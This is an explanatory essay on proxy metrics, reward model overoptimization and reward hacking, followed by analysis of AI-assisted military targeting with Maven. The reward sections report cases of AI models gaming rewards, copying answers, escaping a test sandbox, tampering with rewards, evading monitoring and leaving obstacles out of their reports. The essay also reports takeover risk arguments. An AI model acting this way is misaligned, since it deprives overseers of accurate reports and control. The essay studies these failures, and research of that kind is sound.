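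That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main theorem adds two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either unachievable or unacceptable to the person. This holds, for example, under some technical assumptions if extra units of each attribute bring less and less benefit for the resources they use. Second, a neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the person ends up worse off than any level they name, whichever attributes the objective includes and whatever method the machine uses.

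Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four. No value can fall below zero, and because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The platform's objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The starting values below are invented.

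| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Machine's objective | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the platform starts with very little revenue or engagement. After the midpoint, the objective keeps rising while overall utility falls. The platform's records from the first half would show the two rising together, much as deliveries and value did at McKean's machinery firm when only the number of drivers changed.

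The theorem describes what happens in the limit and does not establish when the turning point occurs. A real system might stop well before reaching it. The theorem also assumes that attributes compete, but a system that has not reached the limits of its resources can often improve several at once. For example, a chatbot that gets better at arithmetic may both please its users and solve more of their problems.

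Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave unchanged any attributes its objective omits, so that gains in the objective are real gains. This is hard to arrange because the designer would need to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is to update the objective regularly so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right choice at the start, when they yield about seven times as much utility per unit of resource as diversity and well-being. At the midpoint all four yield the same amount, and any further change makes matters worse.

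Updating works only if the machine does not waste resources and if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The designer must also be able to observe the neglected attributes. A company that never measures community well-being would not know when it had reached the midpoint.

### How far to push a proxy

Researchers have measured the turning point for one common feedback signal, the predictions of a reward model. People are too slow and expensive to rate every response in training, so laboratories collect a limited number of human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements.

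Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too high in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring this with real people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

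In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score follows

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best result would come from picking among about 150 answers, and a larger choice would make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they later tested up to 60,000.

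Gao and colleagues showed that with ordinary random noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, though the gold score would rise by less than the proxy score. Since the gold score fell, either the noise was unusual or the language model was moving towards answers that the proxy systematically mis-scored.

More encouragingly, they also found that larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing. A language model five times larger peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one, so greater capability did not bring on the decline sooner, but this test was brief and used models that are tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern of a peak followed by a decline in methods that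 train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the engineers allow, the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

σ √(2 × min{K, log(pM)})

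Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and p is the fraction of them that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and log(pM) sets the limit. Allowing more divergence than the data can support brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, extra data adds little. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm but raises the greatest possible gain by only 41%. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalise between similar answers, but when Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

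*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies an agent choosing from a very large set of possible outcomes. An agent that optimises an objective defined by those outcomes has a high probability of a catastrophic result. The practical advice from this work is to limit how far training can move a model from where it started.

None of these experiments tests whether the judgements reflect what people need. The gold model supplied the labels and also scored the results, so a proxy that matched it exactly would have predicted those scores perfectly. In the support chatbot, a reward model that predicted likes without error would still lead the system to style A. Collecting more likes helps a reward model predict users' approval, but it does not close the gap between approval and solved problems.

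### Reward hacking

A system can sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, which engineers call reward hacking. This is easy to see in programming tasks, because the score usually depends on whether a model's code passes automatic tests.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training software agents, describes several cases in which a model copied existing code instead of writing its own. In one, the model had to repair a fault in Django, a widely used web framework, and it found and used the original repair from the project's history, which was available in the test environment. In others, it copied working code from leftover files. The copied code could pass the tests, but the exercise was meant to teach the model to write such code. The engineers removed the project histories and spare copies, and protected the test files from changes by the model.

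Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and repaired the tasks before continuing.

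The honesty reward shows how a sensible measure can fail. Honest answers often contain caveats, so someone comparing ordinary answers might find more caveats in the more honest ones. Once training rewarded caveats as a sign of honesty, the model could produce them whether or not they were informative.

By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. It restored each one only after it was fixed. Automated monitors had already flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

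Anthropic then tested how much harm such faults could do. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible, then put it through simulated security exercises. The model broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same exercises on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

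This is strong evidence of a cause, because the experiment compared the same model with and without the training. The analysts of the Ho Chi Minh Trail had no such comparison. But Anthropic selected environments it knew to be faulty, so the experiment shows what can happen without quality control, not how often ordinary training has this effect. Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents it was investigating, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests.

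Researchers have tried to limit the damage from cheating they fail to prevent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop a model that later learned to cheat on programming tasks from misbehaving elsewhere, but it did not work. Another approach changes the training instructions so that the model learns to associate cheating with being told to cheat. Anthropic cites a 2025 study in which this reduced reward hacking, though in Anthropic's own experiments longer training sometimes made the method less effective.

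### Reports that leave out obstacles

People who supervise an AI agent often rely on its own account of what it did. If that account leaves out a problem, the work can look complete when it isn't. OpenAI found that two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes this finding from the models' system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with them.

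On most alignment tests, the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. Zvi argues that there may be a decline that the similar scores don't show. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when someone was testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Training could produce such omissions if graders gave higher marks to reports that sounded complete. That would fit the pattern of the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI has not established it as the cause. The models may instead have become worse at judging which details a reader needs. In either case, the supervisor loses the information needed to tell whether a task that looks finished actually is.

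### Where the comparison with soldiers fails

Soldiers given a poor metric in Vietnam or Iraq still had their own idea of what the war was for. An officer told to find weapons caches could see that attacks were increasing and say so. One air commander in Laos held his crews to strict standards for claiming hits on trucks, although looser standards would have made their results look better.

The support chatbot has no information about the mission beyond what its training provides. It is trained on likes, so it cannot detect that it is solving fewer problems. Engineers who want it to act on the mission have to include the mission in its training.

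Large language models are a less clear case, because they have learned much about human purposes from human writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that Anthropic's deliberately corrupted model behaved normally when nothing suggested that anyone was grading it. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the prompt included a notice that its answer would be graded and a clearly visible grader, researchers could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. So the model had kept its sense of what people consider acceptable, but stopped acting on it when a score was available.

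*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave a small OpenAI model several stages of training in good character, then rewarded it in programming environments where it could cheat. The researchers measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass these tests only by cheating, so its pass rate is its rate of cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking, so teaching values first may not be enough.

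OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported a better result. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, taught models to read and reason about a written set of rules before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in another, although some serious failures remained. This result is compatible with the character study, which rewarded cheating after teaching the values. Training can apparently give a model something like an understanding of the mission, but later training on a bad signal can override it.

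In reinforcement learning, the choice of metric helps determine whether the system pursues the intended aim or the metric itself. In Blanken and Lepore's model of war, a force also pursues one or the other, but the leadership's choice of metric does not affect which. A poor choice of metric in reinforcement learning can therefore do lasting damage, because the system may learn to pursue high scores and continue to do so in unrelated tasks.

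Engineers are better off than generals in other respects. For example, Anthropic could discard three days of bad training and continue from an earlier copy of the model, whereas a commander cannot return an army to the state it was in before it learned to inflate body counts.

### Whether corrections are keeping pace

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks training for high scores could end in disaster. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, he said there was a high risk that within three years AI systems would take over, pursuing their own goals with people no longer able to stop them. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary of the argument in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get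 them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports the next step, in which a system comes to treat restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its task.

Christiano's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test got around the limits of their environment and reached the internet. According to Fakti, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in actions against Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano said the agents were cheating to get a good mark.

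Christiano does not necessarily mean that a takeover is likely when he says "high risk". He said he had no quantitative model and that any figure would be a subjective opinion. According to Infobae, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three in September. In the lecture, he compared the risk to a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, but hoped it would be much lower in practice.

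The early steps of his argument have good support. Anthropic's experiment shows that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to attack computer systems for the sake of a score. The later steps have less support. According to Wiblin's summary, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not come to see people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Anthropic's corrupted model also behaved normally when it saw no sign of a grader. A system that wants a good score on its current task could still do a lot of damage, but a takeover seems to require a goal that extends beyond the task.

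The main evidence that corrections are keeping pace is that rates of misbehaviour are falling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the model of that name as the world's most intelligent and aligned. The company had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, overstepped them in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

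Outside testers have also found low rates in the newest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Gray Swan warns that even small rates add up because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If a company's agents had 1,000 such chances a day, they would cheat eight times at a rate of 0.8% and 41 times at a rate of 4.1%.

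Companies have also become more willing to act on a bad result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that OpenAI withheld after planning to release it in October 2026. The model gave up less easily on difficult tasks than earlier models, but it sometimes went ahead without permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, because the measured results were good.

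These improvements show that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating they know how to test for, but they may still miss other kinds. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of the behaviour behind its security incidents, and said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A single test can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped its limits in OpenAI's test, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

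## AI-assisted targeting: speed, volume and strategic results

The US military uses language models to help choose what to bomb. In its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, its main targeting software ran Anthropic's Claude. Officials and reporters mostly described the software's contribution by counting targets. Those counts measure performance, in this case how fast the military could find and strike targets. There is much less evidence about whether the strikes achieved US aims in the war.

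### What the Maven Smart System does

The software, called the Maven Smart System, came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting with algorithms. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the system's two main parts. The first is a set of computer vision algorithms, which contractors trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery to detect objects such as vehicles. The military then ran these algorithms on footage from war zones. The second is a single display, built by the software company Palantir, that combines text with feeds from drones, radar and satellites.

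Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* says that Maven helps staffs identify possible targets, rank them, recommend weapons and assess the results of strikes. Planners used to print out documents and wait for senior commanders to review them, which could take hours or days. In May 2025 the director of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery said that more than 20,000 people in 35 military organisations were using the system.

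Maven is a decision aid, because people formally decide what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. In practice, they may not exercise that authority much. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) draws on an interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. She described an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had picked each target.

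### Targets struck and targets processed

US forces struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, according to a Pentagon count that Singh takes from the *Financial Times*. This is a measure of performance, like the sorties against approved targets in ALSSA's City A example, because it counts what the force did. A count of targets destroyed would come closer to measuring effectiveness because it would describe a change on the enemy's side, but it still would not show whether Iran had lost anything essential.

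A second figure is that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The figure comes from Manson, and GZERO Media cites no test or official document for it. It is also a measure of performance, but it is less directly tied to events on the battlefield than the Pentagon's count because it describes what the software could handle. Over those four days the United States struck about 500 targets a day, a tenth of that capacity. Maven's capacity therefore probably did not limit the number of strikes, and doubling it might have made no difference.

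It is also unclear what counts as processing a target. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Singh quotes, says language models can help identify a much larger pool of potential targets. The extra targets could be missile launchers that analysts would have missed, or buildings that nobody should bomb.

If one aim of the war was to stop Iran from hitting American forces, the early evidence of effectiveness is not encouraging. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that calls Iran's opening attack on US bases "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". Defences intercepted most of it, but an undetected drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. But the attack might have been much larger without the American strikes. A fair test would compare the number of missiles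 and drones Iran launched each day with an estimate of what it could otherwise have launched.

By November, the war had not settled the conflict, if that was its aim. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress was then divided over how to respond to the prospect of renewed military action against Iran, and had still not approved a $67 billion request to pay for the conflict. Anyone who claims that the campaign worked has to account for this, and cannot do so by citing the number of targets struck. The unsettled conflict is not evidence against Maven in particular, since a war can fail to settle a dispute however well the staff chooses its targets.

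Harm to civilians is also an outcome. Singh reports that Iran's Red Crescent said by mid-March that the American and Israeli campaign had damaged more than 20,000 non-military buildings, over 17,000 of them residential. The figure comes from an organisation in one of the warring countries and does not separate American strikes from Israeli ones.

### Eighty-six seconds per decision

Summers, writing in War on the Rocks in 2026, calculates that a widely cited tempo of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. Dividing the 86,400 seconds in a day by 1,000 does give about 86 seconds, but this is the average gap between strikes. It equals the time spent on each decision only if one person or team makes all the decisions, one after another, on that same day.

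Fifty teams working in parallel would each have 72 minutes per target, and a single team working around the clock for 30 days before the war would have 43. Some of the first day's list was probably ready in advance. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours. Together with the Pentagon's count for four days, that figure suggests the pace over the next three days was only about a third of the first day's. A staff working through a prepared list would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of munitions.

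The figure does apply to any step that every target must pass through one at a time. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 strikes would have 86 seconds for each if they worked 24 hours without sleep, or 43 seconds in a 12-hour shift. Staffs also can't do every check in advance, because people move in and out of buildings.

The total time spent checking targets is more informative than the time between strikes. Suppose a proper check takes one person an hour. Checking 1,000 targets then takes 125 people one eight-hour shift. If software generates 5,000 targets for the same shift, they have 12 minutes for each. They could instead check 1,000 properly and not strike the rest, but then the software's extra capacity would lead to few extra strikes.

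### The school at Minab

The US missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war is better evidence of haste than the 86 seconds. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 dead. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

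In March, Singh reported that it was unclear whether AI played any role in the strike. Most of what has emerged since comes from officials who described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express, summarising that account, reports that US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times adds that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Officials also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff. Some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven in particular to flag outdated intelligence.

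How much AI contributed is still in dispute. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, and both could be true. According to The New Indian Express, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault, but it has built new tools to re-check the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon had not released its report by late October, so these findings rest on what unnamed officials told reporters. Separately, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

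The missiles hit a building on the target list, so the school presumably counted towards the first day's total. The strike would also have counted as a success on a measure of how accurately missiles reached their aim points.

A slower process would not necessarily have spared the school, because the database had been wrong for years and staff with more time could have trusted it too. But satellite images showed a playground and sports markings, which would have given anyone who looked at a recent image a reason to stop. Haste probably made it less likely that someone would look, and so did the belief that Maven would catch the problem.

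### "Could we" and "should we"

At Minab the targeting staff was wrong about what the building was. A strike can also damage the aim of a war when the staff is right about the target. Summers describes how British targeting doctrine divides the advice a commander gets between a legal adviser, who considers "could we strike it in compliance with international law", and a policy adviser, who considers "should we?"

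Summers imagines that intelligence has located an enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded area. The identification is sound and the expected civilian harm is within legal limits. But the compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and the commander is in talks with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. The back channel took months to set up, and a strike would almost certainly end it. Public support for the operation is already weak, and allied governments would struggle to defend images of the strike. The commander then prepares to leave for an unknown destination, so someone must decide at once whether to strike.

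The strike would be lawful and would add one to the count of approved targets struck, but holding fire might do more to end the war. "Could we" therefore corresponds roughly to performance and "should we" to effectiveness. The match is inexact because the policy adviser has to forecast an effect, while a measure of effectiveness records what changed afterwards. The legal test also depends partly on likely results, since proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against expected military advantage.

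Summers argues that no algorithm can resolve such a case because the values involved have no common scale. A simpler problem may be missing information. More than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, according to Manson, but a back channel known to only a few officials is unlikely to be in any of them. The software could rank the compound first and be correct given the information it had. A junior officer who had not heard of the talks would make the same recommendation, which is a good reason to have a separate policy adviser. But the adviser can help only with targets that reach them, and at 1,000 targets a day, many may not.

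Summers wants militaries to keep using AI in targeting but proposes that governments redesign oversight, partly by using AI to warn commanders about matters such as the sensitivities of coalition partners.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven has also led to disputed strikes by detecting things that people missed. Shabibi recounts one from 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

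Single cases can't show whether AI makes strikes more or less harmful on average. Shabibi looked for broader evidence in Somalia, where the United States had fought the armed group al-Shabaab for more than a decade. According to Manson, Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) sets out the results. The third row below gives deaths per strike.

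| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. If Maven helped the military find more targets, which was one of its purposes, it could have contributed to civilian deaths without making any individual strike less accurate.

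The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weaker. It compares about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

Any of several other changes around the time Maven arrived could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Bot Mutiny quotes the study's conclusion that establishing AI's role across enough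 cases is "nigh impossible".

The underlying counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* calls Airwars's data an important source, but warns that researchers may attribute another country's strike to the United States because several countries operate in Somalia. US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths over its years of operations there, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, which relays reporting by the *Guardian*.

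Palantir said in response to the study that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The article included no reply from the Pentagon.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to claims that the benefit is proven, but the changes in the rules make it equally hard to exclude a benefit, because the toll under looser rules might have been even higher without Maven. Manson reports that the first Maven models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%, which makes a large benefit doubtful. However, the models had been trained on Somali footage, so they may have done better in Somalia.

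A better study would compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, as Coastal Command did when its aircraft switched off their radar on alternate weeks. The military may not have the records to do this. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that Central Command later said it "did not know".

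Al Jazeera reports that the United States has carried out 190 strikes in Somalia since Donald Trump returned to office, compared with 51 during Joe Biden's entire presidency. These figures don't measure whether the strikes weakened al-Shabaab. The group still controls large areas, and in 2025 its fighters came within 40 km of the capital. Some analysts describe a "strategic stalemate" that air strikes have failed to break. The increase in strikes is not evidence that they prevented al-Shabaab from taking the capital, although they may have.

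### The case for speed

Advocates of AI in targeting argue that speed can decide battles. If rival powers use AI to choose targets faster, they say, a military that does not keep up may lose engagements and eventually the war. Summers worries about how speed affects oversight but accepts that matching an adversary's capabilities is a baseline requirement.

The argument is most convincing for targets that move. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile expert whom Singh quotes, thinks AI image recognition may help American and Israeli forces find ballistic missile launchers in drone footage that soldiers once had to watch for hours. Suppose a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes after a drone films it. A staff that takes two hours to notice it and approve a strike will always be too late, but one that takes 20 minutes has a chance each time. Destroying a launcher before it fires prevents it from hitting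 a city or a base, so better performance leads almost directly to better results.

Speed matters less against a building, which will still be there the next day. Advocates could reply that an opening assault has to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy moves equipment out of them or fires back, and that a short war may kill fewer people than a long one. That is a serious reason to strike many targets on the first day, but a weaker reason to choose them in a hurry, since staff can find out weeks ahead that a building is a school.

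Faster software could also leave more time for judgement. If it had located the commander in Summers's example an hour earlier, the policy adviser would have had an extra hour to think about the ceasefire talks. But a headquarters that judges itself by targets struck will probably spend the time it saves on more targets.

### Using AI to measure effects

AI might also help with measures of effectiveness, as DeWees (2018), then a US Air Force captain, argued in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*. DeWees defines an effect as a change in an adversary's intentions. A bomb dropped on an insurgent position affects the people nearby, their relatives and others who only hear about it, and their reactions may change over the following weeks. No staff can follow all this, so people answer easier questions, namely what they wanted the effect to be, how a stereotyped enemy would react, or what happened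 at the scene straight afterwards.

Frightened people see more risk and feel less in control, so they may stop fighting, while angry people see less risk and want retribution. According to DeWees, people tend to overestimate how much fear an enemy will feel and underestimate the anger. Algorithms could estimate both from voices, faces and text, across a wide area and for weeks after a strike. DeWees adds that a narrow program trained to measure fear would not adjust its results to send good news up the chain of command. That is less true of today's language models, which can be trained to give answers that please the people who rate them, as happened with GPT-4o.

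DeWees was more cautious in a later War on the Rocks article, *Measuring War*, which states that AI cannot observe effects on an adversary's judgement. People would have to estimate whether each military action had made the enemy's leaders less likely to rely on force. AI could then learn from a database of these estimates which actions tend to work, and against whom. Units that assess their own missions are likely to be too optimistic, so DeWees wanted separate assessors who answer to different bosses, and an average of several independent estimates.

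This would apply AI to the measures that staffs find hardest, and it is more practical than it was in 2018 because language models can now process reports in bulk. But the predictions could be no better than the estimates behind them. An assessor may never learn what an enemy leader was thinking, whereas the convoy analysts could check whether a ship had reached port. Averaging reduces random errors but not a mistake that all the assessors share. An enemy who knew that software was being used to detect fear could fake it. DeWees reports no trial of the idea, so its value is unknown.

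### What the counts leave out

Much of the critics' case also comes from DeWees. Leaders who have to account for progress often report how many missions they flew or bombs they dropped, because the effect on the enemy is much harder to observe. Igloo White's truck claims and the body counts in Vietnam are earlier examples. Critics worry that AI will increase the results that are easy to count and draw attention away from the political ones. Summers notes that a lawful strike can anger a third party whose support a settlement needs, divide a coalition, or end local people's cooperation with the force.

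Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval of each strike might not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Even a careful officer who accepts or rejects targets one at a time has no occasion to ask whether the campaign needs another 500. An autonomous weapons treaty might not help either. Governments considered in November whether to start negotiating one, but Bot Mutiny reports that it would not cover Maven, because the UN definition includes only systems that both select and strike a target.

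The critics rely heavily on past wars and hypothetical cases. The closest thing to direct evidence from the war with Iran is the officials' account of Minab, in which a demand for a very large opening assault left less time to check each target. The demand came from the administration, but Maven made it easier to meet, and a staff without Maven would probably have had to offer a shorter list of targets.

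## Keeping automated decisions tied to their purpose

A welfare agency can learn more about its results than a wartime headquarters can, because it can reopen a claim and check whether the decision was right. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 benefit awards a month, of which 300 are too high and 200 too low. Its caseworkers have time to review 1,000 awards a month. The agency buys software that ranks awards for review, and judges the software by how many overpayments the caseworkers find.

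The software learns from past overpayments, and the 1,000 awards at the top of its list include 240 of the 300 that are too high. A random choice would include about 30, so by the agency's measure the software is eight times better than chance. But those 1,000 include only 10 of the 200 awards that are too low, while a random choice would include about 20. The people who receive the other 190 go on getting less than the law entitles them to.

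### Deriving the measures

The benefits agency started with something it could already count. The National Research Council's *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013), a report on equipping infantry squads, describes eight steps US Army analysts follow to develop measures. The analysts choose the measures only at the seventh step. The table applies these steps to the agency.

| Step | Benefits agency |
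|---|---|
| 1. Overall purpose | Everyone receives the amount the law provides |
| 2. Supporting objective | Caseworkers correct wrong awards, whether too high or too low |
| 3. Key question | Do they correct more when software chooses the awards they review? |
| 4. Issue behind the question | Past reviews looked for overpayments, so the records contain few underpayments |
| 5. Hypothesis | Software trained on both kinds of error will find many more underpayments and nearly as many overpayments |
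| 6. Data needed | The correct amounts for a random sample of awards |
| 7. Measures | Performance: the share of reviewed awards that contain an error. Effectiveness: the share of all awards still wrong after review |
| 8. Scenario for collecting the data | A trial in which the software ranks some awards and the old method ranks the rest |

At step 4 the agency would have discovered that its records were one-sided, before it had chosen a measure or trained anything.

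The Army's steps produce separate hypotheses. The agency can join them into a chain, as McCormick did for foot patrols, and write down what it assumes at each link.

| Link | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranks wrong awards near the top | Today's errors resemble past ones | A random sample of low-ranked awards contains many errors |
| Caseworkers correct the errors | They have time to check and do not simply trust the ranking | A second caseworker who has not seen the ranking often decides differently |
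| People then receive the right amount | People can answer the agency's queries | Many who lost their benefit because they did not reply were entitled to it |

The third link is the easiest to overlook. If the agency stops paying people who do not return a form, it will record each case as a corrected overpayment.

A staff can take such assumptions from research on similar cases, work them out for itself, or combine the two. McCormick warns that no two situations are exactly alike. The agency might borrow its first assumption from a tax office that ranks returns for audit, but benefit errors could change whenever the government changes the rules. McCormick also repeats advice from the political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba to identify as many observable consequences of a hypothesis as possible. For example, if caseworkers are correcting errors, few people should win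 appeals against their decisions.

The National Research Council's committee described communications, intelligence and logistics equipment that performed well in demonstrations by Army research centres but was not effective in the field. Sergeants back from deployment called it "Conex-fillers", after a type of shipping container, because it was too much trouble to learn. The committee thought this was most likely because the Army had not provided tactics for using the equipment, integrated it with other systems or trained the squads properly.

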